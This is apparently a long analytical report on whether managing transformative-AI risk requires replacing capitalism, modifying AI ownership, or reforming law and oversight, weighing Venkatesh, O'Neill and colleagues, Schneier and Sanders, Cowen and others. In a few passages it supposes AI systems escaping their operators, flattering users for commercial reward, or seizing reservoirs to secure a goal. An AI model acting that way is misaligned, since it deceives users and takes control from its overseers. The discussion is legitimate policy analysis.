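# Whether transformative AI requires changing the economic system or only its institutions

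## The question, the three answers and what each must do for safety

Competing, investor-funded private companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems. People who worry about the dangers of these systems disagree about how much of this arrangement must change to make the dangers manageable. Some hold that private, profit-seeking ownership must stop being the main way of organising production. Others would keep markets but change who owns AI or what its owners pursue. A third group would leave AI companies private and profit-seeking but change the law, oversight and taxes around them. The dispute is about safety, so justice, growth and jobs matter here only where they affect the likelihood of a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human influence.

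Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) wrote the original definition for a philanthropic funder in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and added more concrete tests. AI would qualify, for example, if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker. It would also qualify if AI surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main driver of a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. A system can therefore be transformative without matching people at everything or having anything like consciousness. Some writers require only effects as large as those of electricity or the combustion engine.

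### Capitalism, markets and the institutions around them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Capitalism* (2026) shows that scholars have not agreed on a definition of capitalism, or even on whether it is only an economic system. The philosopher Venkatesh (2024) has a definition that suits a question about who decides. An economy is capitalist to the extent that private owners, or people acting for them, make the decisions about production under the incentives and constraints of market competition. No country is purely capitalist, since states and other bodies produce things everywhere, so the word applies to an economy in which this way of deciding predominates.

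On this definition, a firm can operate in a market without being capitalist. A worker-run bakery buys flour and sells bread at market prices, but the people who decide what to bake do so as members of a cooperative, not as investors. A state-owned firm that competes for customers also depends on market prices, but its managers answer to a government. A command economy removes the competition as well, and planners set output by political authority. Capitalist firms also organise some work without markets, since managers inside an ordinary corporation give their staff orders rather than trade with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), private ownership of capital is the defining feature of capitalism, and markets could in principle exist without it. Socialists disagree about whether to use markets. Some would rely on them extensively, as the Internet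 Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, while others want central planning or planning by decentralised participation.

The distinction matters in practice for AI because even if every large AI company became a worker cooperative, the cooperatives could still compete to release the next model first.

In this report, an economic system is a set of answers to three questions: who owns productive assets, what the owners try to maximise, and how their separate decisions fit together. Institutions such as courts, regulators, tax authorities and treaties surround the system. Where to draw the line between the two is partly a choice. Institutionalist economists hold that law and property rights constitute capitalism, so no economy exists apart from the law, and even a new liability statute would change the system. The distinction is still useful because a parliament can set up a regulator without taking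 anyone's shares, and a proposal to take them would meet different opponents and carry different risks.

### Three positions and their borders

Replacement is the position that private, profit-seeking ownership must stop being the main way of organising production. Venkatesh defends it cautiously. He is more confident that the economy should become less capitalist than that capitalism should lose its predominance. He argues for both on the ground that markets neglect the interests of people in the far future, including their interest in humanity's survival.

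Modification keeps markets but substantially changes ownership, profit or growth, at least in AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose one version in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They work in post-growth economics, a family of views that reject GDP growth as the goal of rich countries. They would convert the core AI laboratories into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, cap the resources that AI consumes, and govern the technology as a global commons.

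The third position, institutional reform, keeps AI firms private and profit-seeking but changes the law, oversight, liability and taxes that apply to them. In a March 2025 essay, the computer scientist Stephen Casper described AI safety as a struggle with no end date and named its priorities as government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. Casper does not defend private ownership, but his programme can be carried out without changing it.

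These positions are rivals, even on the left. The US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies put 50 per cent of their stock into a public fund. This counts as modification because the state would become a large shareholder in companies that continue to trade. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes the plan from a socialist position. It describes AI as primarily a means of shifting income and power from labour to capital, and calls for a movement against AI rather than a public stake in it.

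The borders between the answers still blur. Suppose a government may forbid a company to release a model. The shareholders still own the company, take the profits and can sell their shares, but they no longer have sole control over whether and when to release a model, which is about the most important decision an AI company makes. By Venkatesh's measure, the economy has become a little less capitalist. He would say the same of a tax on pollution, though most economists who favour such taxes would not call themselves anticapitalists. At the other border, O'Neill and colleagues see a strong argument for nationalising AI development (putting it under state ownership and control) or handing it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. In the AI sector, at least, either change is hard to tell from replacement. Proposals are better classified by what they do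 to owners' powers than by the names their supporters give them.

### What could go wrong, and why markets come into it

Four dangers recur in the debate. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse means that someone uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by designing a weapon. Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states gain so much power from AI that nobody can hold them to account. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover.

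Many computer scientists take the worst outcomes of advanced AI seriously, though most do not expect them. In a survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 38 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

Much technical research aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to serve the goals of the people who operate them. Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems on society, and the people in charge of the systems are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which does what its users want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying a city, and which remains a permanent danger for institutional reasons. One reader objected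 under the essay that alignment is still necessary, since without it more and more people would gain access to systems indifferent to whether humans live. Casper replied that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already. Another reader questioned the premise of an endless struggle, arguing that within a few decades, systems far more capable than people would transform the coordination problems that now look stubborn. These objections weaken the case for relying on institutions alone, but they do not show that alignment is sufficient, and the first reader expressly denied believing that it is.

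Two ideas from economics connect these dangers to the market. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. If a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear a cost that the price of access didn't include. A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A company that spends six months making its model harder to turn into a weapon lowers the risk for everybody, including its competitors' customers, but can't charge them for it. Sellers who care about profit will tend to produce too much of the harm and too little of the protection unless something outside the market corrects them.

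In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, expects AI to corrode liberal democracy by amplifying the existing concentration of capital. He thinks this danger would remain even if every product worked and no user meant harm. His personal essay contains no measurements, but the mechanism he describes is a useful warning that safe products do not guarantee a safe society.

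### Technology problems and capitalism problems

The writer Ted Chiang remarked in 2021 that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) took up his remark and tried to sort fears about the technology from fears about the economic system. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

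Schneier and Sanders treat it as a problem of technology when AI systems lack context, mix up facts or fall for simple tricks. They treat other questions as matters of incentive: whether the benefits of AI spread widely, who pays for its energy, and whether developers take publishers' work without paying. Their main illustration is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Their example of AI under other incentives is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities, funding agencies and supercomputing centres built on existing public computers, with properly licensed data and hydropower. They want such public AI to counterbalance corporate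 AI, but they do not ask for corporate AI to be abolished.

Their remedies are mostly institutional reforms. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments to tax profits adequately and redistribute the proceeds, and regulators to enforce antitrust law strongly. They would also give corporations a legal duty to stakeholders beyond their majority shareholders, which is a bigger change because it alters a company's purpose.

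The sorting is useful but less clean than the title implies. Schneier and Sanders class sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they attribute it to developers' choice to please users, which is a commercial motive. Incentives can therefore cause technical faults. The same may be true of dangerous capabilities, since engineers might know how to test a model properly but lack the months to do it.

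They also dismiss pauses in AI research, moratoria on data centres and government screening of the most capable models. They argue that such proposals treat a social problem as a technical one, and that China's success with models anyone can download shows that pledges to hold back are futile. The point about China concerns rivalry between countries, which their own remedies do not address. A country that taxes its AI companies and breaks up the largest still faces foreign competition, and may have more domestic companies competing as well. None of the four reforms would directly stop a company from releasing a model that its engineers cannot control.

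Philosophers have proposed stricter tests for blaming capitalism. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Rahel Jaeggi, requires that a fault be distinctive to capitalism, be caused primarily by it and occur systematically with it. An AI system that escapes its operators would be as dangerous in a ministry as in a company, so that danger alone is not distinctive to capitalism. Cutting safety work to beat a competitor looks more like a capitalist fault, though states also compete. But policymakers do not have to settle whether capitalism is to blame, because the safety case for public ownership depends on whether it would reduce or increase such corner-cutting.

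### Six safety tasks

The following list sets out safety tasks that somebody has to do whether AI belongs to shareholders, cooperatives or the state. This report uses the list to compare the positions, though none of the writers above uses it.

1. Make developers bear the harm they do to others, or avoid it. Liability, insurance and taxes can put the cost back into the developer's accounts, and outright prohibition can stand in where they fail. They fail when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or leaves nobody to sue. A state laboratory does not escape the problem, since its officials do not pay for its accidents either.

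2. Remove the gain from cutting safety to be first, across borders too. A race is a contest in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. A rule that binds every company in one country deals with the domestic race and may leave the international one worse.

3. Give overseers true information. The developer knows what its tests found, and a regulator, a minister or a board of worker-owners may know only what the developer chooses to tell them. Commercial secrecy gets in the way in one arrangement and official secrecy in another.

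4. Be able to halt training or release in time. This takes legal authority, a technical means of stopping the work, and somebody willing to use both before the harm occurs, when the evidence is still open to dispute and the money is already gone.

5. Keep people's income and influence if their labour is no longer needed. The two can separate. A monthly payment from the state replaces a wage, but not the bargaining power of a worker who can walk out. O'Neill and colleagues make a related point when they argue that redistributing income does not produce economic democracy while disparities in wealth, and so in power, remain. The task belongs on a list about safety because people whom neither employers nor governments need may be unable to correct what AI is doing to them.

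6. Leave no owner, private or public, with unchecked power. Milton Friedman defended capitalism partly because it separates economic from political power, so that each can offset the other. John Rawls objected that concentrated wealth undermines the political equality of citizens. Each man identified a real hazard. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, see Rawls's hazard in today's AI companies, and call their concentration of wealth and power society's greatest risk. Friedman's would return if a government owned the only frontier developer, the body that builds the most capable models.

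The tasks conflict with one another. A single national project could halt work more easily than ten competing companies could, but it would put the most capable AI under one authority. Breaking up the largest companies spreads power but may increase the number of competitors. A regulator strong enough to demand every test result and stop any release would itself need oversight. An arrangement can therefore do well on four of the six tasks and still be dangerous, depending on which two it neglects.

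## Philosophical arguments that markets neglect catastrophic risk

Making developers bear the harm they do is hardest when most of the victims do not exist yet. In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, Venkatesh (2025) bases an argument against capitalism on this difficulty. He addresses longtermists, meaning philosophers and donors who think the best way to benefit others is to improve the very distant future. Most of them defend capitalism or say nothing about it, but Venkatesh thinks their own premises count against it.

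Those premises concern how many people are still to come. Fewer than ten billion people are alive now, while the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at a hundred trillion in their most cautious estimate. Venkatesh notes that others give much lower figures, but he needs to assume only that effects on the far future count for something when we compare economic systems. He also thinks this assumption is safer for systems than for single actions, because the effects of one person's donation may disappear over the centuries, while an economic system pushes a great many decisions in the same direction.

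### Why prices leave out most of the people at risk

In a market, people influence production by paying for what they want. Future people cannot pay today, so whatever a company does to them is an externality. The philosopher John Broome has described a partial solution. A forester must choose between planting oaks and redwoods, which nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest before she dies, and her buyer will pay more for the trees that the next buyer is likely to want, and so on down to the people who finally use the timber. The tastes of these distant customers can therefore affect what she plants.

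Venkatesh answers that the chain of sales may break. A state may seize the forest, people may come to think it wrong to sell land, or civilisation may collapse. However confident the forester is about what people will want in ten thousand years, she must be less confident that they will both want it and be connected to her by an unbroken chain. Over a long enough period, her incentive shrinks to almost nothing. The argument is even stronger for extinction, which would leave no customers at the end of the chain.

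Survival is also a public good. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invents something that makes human extinction much less likely. The company has some reason to deploy the invention because its shareholders want to survive. But it considers only their benefit, and the billions of other people who would gain have no reason to pay, since they would be just as safe if somebody else did.

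As an invented example of how large the gap can be, suppose the invention costs $1 billion to deploy and is worth $10 to each person alive. The total benefit to eight billion people is $80 billion. If Alphabet has five million shareholders, their share is $50 million, so a company that considers only its owners won't deploy the invention. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a slightly useful AI system that makes extinction more likely. People would be glad if Alphabet kept it off the market, but each would rather that others paid the company to do so. This part of the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because the example includes only people who are alive now.

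### Discounting, and how much it matters for AI

An investor who can earn interest values a benefit less the later it comes. At an interest rate r, a benefit of B dollars in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t dollars today. Long-term US government debt, among the safest investments, has returned a thirty-year average of 1.7 per cent a year above inflation. Venkatesh calculates that an investor who discounts at that rate prefers $20 now to $100 in a century, or to $400 million in a thousand years. He contrasts this with the 0.1 per cent rate used in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on climate change. At Stern's rate, $20 now is worth about the same as $22 in a century or $54 in a thousand years.

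Stern's figure was his estimate of c, the yearly chance that society ends. Venkatesh uses the idea to explain why investors should discount more than society even if they are not impatient. Capital markets could also end while society continues, with a yearly chance m. A revolution or a mass expropriation would end them, and a peaceful change in what people think it right to own might too. A planner who cares equally about every generation discounts at roughly c, because there may be nobody left to enjoy later benefits. An investor loses her return in either event, so she discounts at roughly c + m. Company managers may discount even more, because their own firm can fail while the market survives and they may retire before a distant benefit arrives.

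The reasoning about c and m is sound, but comparing 1.7 per cent with 0.1 exaggerates the difference, because the first is a return on money and the second a discount on welfare. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) sets out a formula that economists commonly use to discount money, which in simplified form is ρ = δ + ηg. Here ρ is the discount rate, δ the pure preference for earlier benefits, g the growth rate of consumption, and η how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at 0.1 per cent, g at 1.5 per cent and η at 1, even Venkatesh's planner would discount money at 1.6 per cent, almost the market rate. The difference remains large for deaths, because a death is no less bad when the victim would have been rich. A planner would give a future death nearly full weight, while a company that expects to pay damages for it would still discount those damages.

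The effect of discounting also depends on when the loss would occur. Over ten years, a rate of 1.7 per cent reduces the weight of a loss by only about 15 per cent. If a company neglects an AI catastrophe that might happen within a decade, it does so mainly because the loss would fall on other people.

### The company that cannot afford to hold back

Capitalists need not be selfish, and some of them fund much of the work on catastrophic risk. Venkatesh has two doubts about relying on them. First, the best-known capitalists to embrace longtermism are Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a US court convicted of fraud, and Venkatesh thinks both put their business interests ahead of ethics. His second doubt would apply even if the capitalists were entirely ethical.

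Suppose that altruists run Alphabet and decide not to release a profitable AI system because it might end humanity. Profits fall short of what shareholders want, Alphabet finds it harder to raise capital, and investors move to companies with fewer scruples. The chief executive loses her job. Her successor cares just as much about the future, but she releases the system because she reasons that a competitor will probably release something equally dangerous anyway, and that she would lose her job for nothing by holding back.

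Venkatesh cites Citigroup as a precedent. Its chief executive, Chuck Prince, kept the bank out of new securities built on American mortgages while competitors profited from them. Citigroup's profits and share price lagged, and from 2005 he authorised a rapid expansion into that business despite his reservations. Venkatesh argues that if Prince had continued to refuse, the bank would have kept losing ground or replaced him.

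The successor's reasoning depends on how close the competitor is. If nobody else can build the system for five years, holding back delays its release by five years. The example also assumes that no rule prevents the competitor from releasing the system. If the law forbade every company to release such a system, either chief executive could withhold it without losing investors to a rival.

### From less capitalism to the end of its predominance

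Weak anticapitalism means making the economy less capitalist, and Venkatesh thinks the arguments so far are enough to support it. Taxes and bans can make companies pay for the risks they create or stop creating them, and subsidies can support research on preventing catastrophes. Over-discounting is harder to regulate, though a legal duty to pursue long-term goals might help, and rewarding shareholders who hold their shares for longer might too. The state could also run its own programme to reduce catastrophic risk, or take over the industries most likely to cause a catastrophe, which he says include arms, biotechnology, the nuclear sector and AI. Each measure would make the economy less capitalist by his definition, but private owners could still run most of it.

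Venkatesh's strong claim is that capitalism should stop being predominant. It relies on the further premise that capitalists will block or undo such reforms while they predominate. They tend to favour less tax and less regulation than the average voter. They can withhold investment when a government threatens their interests and pay for lobbying and campaigns, and they own much of the media. Venkatesh cites research finding that US policy follows the preferences of the richest citizens and business groups more closely than those of the average citizen. He admits that governments have passed child labour laws and environmental rules against capitalist opposition, but trade unions, social movements and voters supported those laws, and future people cannot strike, march or vote.

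That last contrast is too sharp for AI. A catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who can vote now, so AI safety rules have a living constituency, much as child labour laws did. The political premise may also undermine the conclusion Venkatesh draws from it. If capitalists are powerful enough to defeat a safety tax, they should also be able to defeat a plan to take away their companies, which would cost them far more. A defender might answer that capitalism has to be replaced only once, while a regulation has to be defended at every election. Venkatesh acknowledges that replacing capitalism may be impossible, or so difficult that longtermists would do better to work for moderate reforms.

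Venkatesh allows one exception to the premise: Rawls's property-owning democracy, in which markets and private ownership remain but so many citizens hold capital that no capitalist class dominates politics. Owners in such a society would lack the power to block reform. Venkatesh does not think the exception weakens his argument much, because capitalism has so far always produced class societies. He adds that if a property-owning democracy is possible, his argument supports either it or the end of capitalism's predominance. This is a large concession, because a property-owning democracy modifies capitalism by spreading ownership while keeping markets, and the strong argument gives no reason to prefer replacing capitalism to modifying it in this way.

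Even if capitalists do block reform, another system might be no better. Venkatesh bases his hope on the noncapitalist parts of present economies, where states provide schools and roads, volunteers write Wikipedia, and governments finance research whose returns come too late for private investors. He infers that some noncapitalist structure would probably supply public goods better than capitalism does. He calls this part of his case more speculative than the rest, which explains his lower confidence in the strong claim.

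His caution is justified. States run schools in economies where markets supply most other things, and he concedes in a footnote that theory and history favour capitalism for private goods. Showing that a better structure exists also does not show that a country leaving capitalism would arrive at it.

### The same worry from the right and from the left

A believer in free markets can reach a related worry from introductory economics alone. If a bakery's machines keep a few neighbours awake, the neighbours can bargain with the baker, who might compensate them. If the bakery fills a city with smoke, too many people are affected for bargaining to work, but the city government can measure and limit the smoke. Smoke that spreads round the world is harder to control, because no government has authority over every source. If the damage also comes decades after the profits, politicians have little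 reason to act in time. And if experts disagree about whether the smoke does any harm, voters cannot easily hold politicians to account.

Catastrophic risk from AI has all of these features, and the potential profits are enormous. An engineer who fears the technology may keep working on it because her employer would replace her if she quit. A supporter of markets who reaches this conclusion may still look to private companies for a remedy, such as relaxing antitrust law so that AI companies can agree to slow down together. The companies would probably charge higher prices and gain more power, and each would be tempted to break the agreement in secret. Relaxing antitrust law is an institutional reform, although the diagnosis of market failure behind it is close to Venkatesh's.

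*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Jacobin, argued from the left that profit-maximising companies push risks onto people who never agreed to bear them. Unlike Venkatesh's theoretical argument, it relied on interviews and reporting. A developer at a leading AI laboratory told Lovely that its leaders sought profit largely to raise funds, but that investors then pressed them to seek more of it. This resembles the story of the altruistic chief executive. Lovely also gave figures that fit the public-good argument. One estimate from September 2022 counted four hundred full-time AI safety researchers, while nearly thirty thousand researchers had attended a single AI conference in 2021. The figures are old, and they don't show whether a noncapitalist economy would have employed more safety researchers.

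Some of Lovely's evidence points to motives other than profit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, told an audience that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI from causing human extinction as sentimental. Lovely names both riches and the glory of creating a superintelligence as motives, and a scientist could also seek that glory in a state laboratory.

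Lovely's later work is closer to Venkatesh's argument about politics. In another Jacobin article, he blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry for the California governor's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. His subsequent book, *Obsolete*, offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

### Cowen's case from compound growth

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from premises much like Venkatesh's but defends markets. He rejects discounting future generations' welfare merely because they come later. He and the philosopher Derek Parfit once asked readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they must die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert. Cowen also grants that future generations cannot make contracts in today's markets, and that present decisions would favour them more if they could.

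Cowen concludes that governments should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, optionally within limits set by human rights. He would count leisure, work in the home and the environment as part of growth, as well as official GDP. His case rests on compounding. If two economies start equally rich and one grows one percentage point faster each year, it will be three times as rich as the other after about 110 years. If it grows five points faster, this takes about 22 years. He calculates that if the United States had grown one point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He thinks that market economies produce the most growth, and therefore look better the more we care about the distant future.

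Venkatesh gives four answers. The first is that capitalism may not deserve the credit for modern growth, which also coincided with scientific breakthroughs, fossil fuels and the spread of the potato. He accepts that comparisons such as North and South Korea count in capitalism's favour, so this answer weakens Cowen's case but doesn't defeat it. The second is that the system that produced past growth may not be the best at producing future growth. That is possible, but it isn't evidence that a particular alternative would do better.

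His third answer is that growth has limits. MacAskill has calculated that if the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years, it would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. This rules out endless growth, but Cowen's argument requires growth for only a century or two. Venkatesh's last answer is that growth may not make people better off. Surveys often find little link between rising GDP and reported happiness over time. Cowen replies that richer people may raise their standard for calling themselves happy, and that surveys leave out the dead, whom a poorer society might have failed to save.

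Venkatesh's last answer includes the point most relevant to AI, that growth may itself increase the risk of extinction. The growth that paid for modern medicine also produced weapons of mass destruction and raised the risk of pandemics. Cowen's principle can accommodate this concern because he recommends sustainable growth, which rules out policies that would end civilisation. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes his later book *Stubborn Attachments* as an argument for the stability of civilisation as well as for long-term growth. He and Venkatesh therefore disagree partly about whether faster growth under capitalism makes extinction more or less likely, a factual question that economists have tried to answer with formal models.

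Cowen disputes the step from externalities and discounting to a verdict on capitalism as a whole, without refuting the arguments that markets fail in these ways. An economy can undervalue the future and still leave later generations better off than its rivals would. His reply applies less to the weak claim than to the strong one, because a ban on releasing one kind of AI system might slow growth a little, while ending the predominance of private ownership could slow it a great deal if Cowen is right about markets.

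### Competition without capitalists

Someone can accept everything Lovely reports and still deny that capitalism is the cause. Competition also exists without private owners. Ministries compete for budgets, scientists for prestige and states for military advantage. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and the Chinese state sets priorities for its AI industry and directs part of the investment in it.

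This reply most weakens the example of the altruistic company, because a state laboratory director who fears a foreign rival can reason exactly as Alphabet's second chief executive does. It also affects the externality argument. A cooperative that sells in a market has no more reason than a corporation to count harm to outsiders, and a government that pays for AI safety also protects foreigners who contribute nothing. The externality and public-good arguments therefore count against uncoordinated decisions of any kind, and only the discounting argument depends directly on private ownership of capital.

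There are still good reasons to think capitalism may speed up the AI race. Private owners keep the returns on the computers they buy, whereas an official who committed a fifth of national income to data centres would gain little personally. A company can also concentrate on profit, while a government has to weigh economic and military gains against the unrest that mass automation could bring. But if the difference in speed turns out to be small, changing who owns the developers would do less for safety than an agreement among the competitors, whoever owned them.

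AI development also differs from ordinary commercial races. Customers generally do not want systems they cannot control, so competition rewards some safety work, at least against failures that customers can notice. And a chief executive who was certain that her system would kill everyone, including her, would gain nothing by releasing it before a competitor did. The race continues because developers disagree about the danger, or think it small enough to accept for the possible gains. Better evidence of danger could therefore slow the race under any system of ownership, provided that it convinced even the least cautious developer.

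### Politicians and people who cannot vote

Future people cannot vote, just as they cannot trade. Cowen observes that political time horizons often extend no further than the next election, whereas a profit-seeking landowner may keep trees standing even if he doesn't care about later generations. Venkatesh considers the same objection to his own argument and grants that voters may be as short-sighted and selfish as capitalists, but he answers that elections leave more room for altruism. A voter who cares about the distant future can vote accordingly, while a capitalist who acts on the same concern may lose his business to a competitor. If people come to care more about distant generations over time, as many effective altruists expect, democratic control would let that concern influence production.

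This answer shows that better decisions are possible, but not that they are likely. Politicians also face competition, and one who raises taxes to protect people in the year 3000 may lose to one who promises tax cuts. The objection applies mainly to Venkatesh's claim that another system would do better, but it also weakens the remedies he proposes under the weak claim, because the same politicians would set the safety tax and appoint the regulator. They have more reason to act when voters themselves feel threatened. Lovely reports that in all but one of the surveys from 2023, more Americans than not thought AI could pose an existential threat to humanity.

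## Arguments for giving up growth or markets as the organising principle

Governments of left and right promise economic growth, and post-growth economists think this shared goal makes AI more dangerous. O'Neill and colleagues call this danger the economic alignment problem. They argue that aligning AI with human values requires aligning the economy with those values first. If the economy aims at endless growth, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligent system with that goal might treat people as raw material for its own expansion. They expect AI to be much safer in an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits.

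### From the economy's goal to the model's goal

This inference has a gap, because engineers do not train a model on a country's economic goals. They first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to earn rewards, for example from people who rate its answers or from automatic checks that its code runs. Neither stage uses GDP, and a laboratory in a planned economy could use the same procedure.

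Commercial aims could still affect a model through the choice of product. An employer will usually pay more for software that does a whole job than for software that helps an employee do it, so companies have a reason to build autonomous agents. Those aims could also shape the rewards used in training, since a company that earns more from longer chats may end up rewarding sycophancy. Commercial pressure can also come after training, for example when a shopkeeper tells a well-behaved model to maximise profit because the shop next door has done so. Researchers have begun to test this last possibility by making models compete for customers.

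None of this gives a model growth as its goal, though it could produce a model that flatters its users or one that acts without supervision. Those dangers are real, but a rule about rewards or agents might address them while GDP kept rising.

O'Neill and colleagues offer no evidence from model training for their inference. In their own data analysis, they estimate how fast various AI measures are growing, compare GDP forecasts, and relate job satisfaction to automation in 417 occupations. To test the inference, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability from laboratories with different incentives, such as a commercial developer and a public project like Switzerland's Apertus.

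People who argue for giving up growth or markets also rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips, and which converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. But the danger comes from pursuing any single quantity without limit, and growth is only one such quantity. The danger would be the same if a cooperative owned the paperclip factory. It would also arise if a cancer charity told a superintelligent system to minimise deaths from cancer, because the system could meet that goal by leaving nobody alive to get cancer.

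### The remedies and how they would work

O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing as an answer to the paperclip problem. A maximiser with several goals adds them up, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in another. A satisficer must reach a minimum level of every social need, x_i ≥ s_i, while keeping every use of resources within its limit, r_j ≤ b_j. Suppose a plan doubles average income but leaves a tenth of the population without clean water. A planner who maximises GDP would accept the plan, while one who satisfices would reject it. O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with social needs on its inner ring and environmental limits on its outer one. They find it harder to imagine catastrophe from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one tasked with maximising GDP.

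An AI system trained to satisfice, meaning to meet a list of thresholds rather than maximise a quantity, could still cause harm, though this is harder to imagine. If it calculates a 99 per cent chance that everyone will have enough water, it can raise that to 99.9 per cent by taking control of the reservoirs, so it may end up maximising the probability of success. The list of thresholds may also be incomplete, and if it omits free elections, a plan that abolishes them can meet every threshold. Satisficing also does not depend on the economic system, because a profit-seeking company could train a satisficing model and a post-growth government could train a maximiser.

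When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of saving the energy, which economists call the rebound effect. A cap on energy or computing power stops total use from rising whatever happens to efficiency. Caps affect catastrophic risk less directly, because a company under an energy cap could serve fewer customers and keep training a dangerous model. A cap meant for safety would have to apply to individual training runs.

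It would also have to tighten over time. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the smallest model able to score above 60 per cent on a standard test of knowledge halved in size every 3.3 months between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, a model about a twelfth of the size could reach the same score a year later. The estimate rests on five data points. The computing power needed probably fell more slowly than model size, because developers may train smaller models for longer.

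O'Neill and colleagues would also give priority to tool AI, meaning specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that make decisions for them. The philosopher Ivan Illich distinguished tools that a person controls from tools that make a person dependent, and O'Neill and colleagues put AI agents in the second group. They endorse a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. A system that takes no actions has fewer ways to escape control. But anyone who can connect it to software that carries out its suggestions can turn it into an agent, and malicious people can still use a tool to do harm.

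Governing AI as a commons means that many bodies with overlapping authority, from local to global, regulate its data, energy and computing power. O'Neill and colleagues take this approach from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and present it as an alternative to both markets and central control. It would spread power widely, which helps with the sixth safety task. Its effect on the fourth task, halting in time, depends on the voting rule. If any one body can authorise a model's release, the most permissive body decides, whereas giving every body a veto leaves the decision to the most cautious.

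O'Neill and colleagues expect their proposed non-profit, collectively owned laboratories to ease the race between companies, reasoning that a laboratory without profit-seeking shareholders has less to gain from winning. They cite research suggesting that such organisations meet people's needs better than shareholder-owned companies and respond more to environmental problems, but that research is about businesses in general. A non-profit laboratory would still need expensive computers, and its staff might believe that humanity's safety depended on their finishing first.

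Many of these remedies do not require a new economic system. A regulator with the right powers could limit the computing power used in a training run, tax data centres for their environmental costs, or bar autonomous agents from some kinds of work. Converting the laboratories into non-profits would take a law that overrides or buys out their shareholders, and a global commons would take treaties, but shops and farms could carry on as before under either. Only giving up growth as a national goal requires a different economic system, and the safety case for doing so depends on the paper's weakest inference.

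A better argument available to post-growth economists is that governments whose voters judge them by growth may refuse to impose a cap strict enough to matter, or may abandon it in the first recession. On this view, the pursuit of growth endangers people by limiting the rules that governments are willing to adopt, whatever goals the AI models have. This political claim would gain support if governments that care less about GDP turned out to regulate dangerous technology more strictly.

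### What a planner would need to know

O'Neill and colleagues go beyond caps and cooperatives to suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, might let societies allocate resources by need instead of price. This revives a dispute that the economist Ludwig von Mises began in 1920, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

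Mises argued that without private owners of factories and materials there are no market prices for them, and that a planner cannot compare costs without those prices. For example, a planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one may know how many tonnes of each material she would need, but not which material other builders would miss more. Market prices would show this roughly, because those builders are bidding for the same steel and concrete. The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where goods piled up.

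Part of the planner's job is to calculate how much of each good to produce. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote this calculation as x = Ax + d, where x is the total output of each good, d is what consumers want, and A lists how much of each good is needed to make a unit of the others. Suppose that a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel to produce, a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and consumers want 70 units of steel and 100 of electricity. Industry must then produce 100 units of steel and 150 of electricity, because the two industries use up the difference. Computers can solve far larger such systems.

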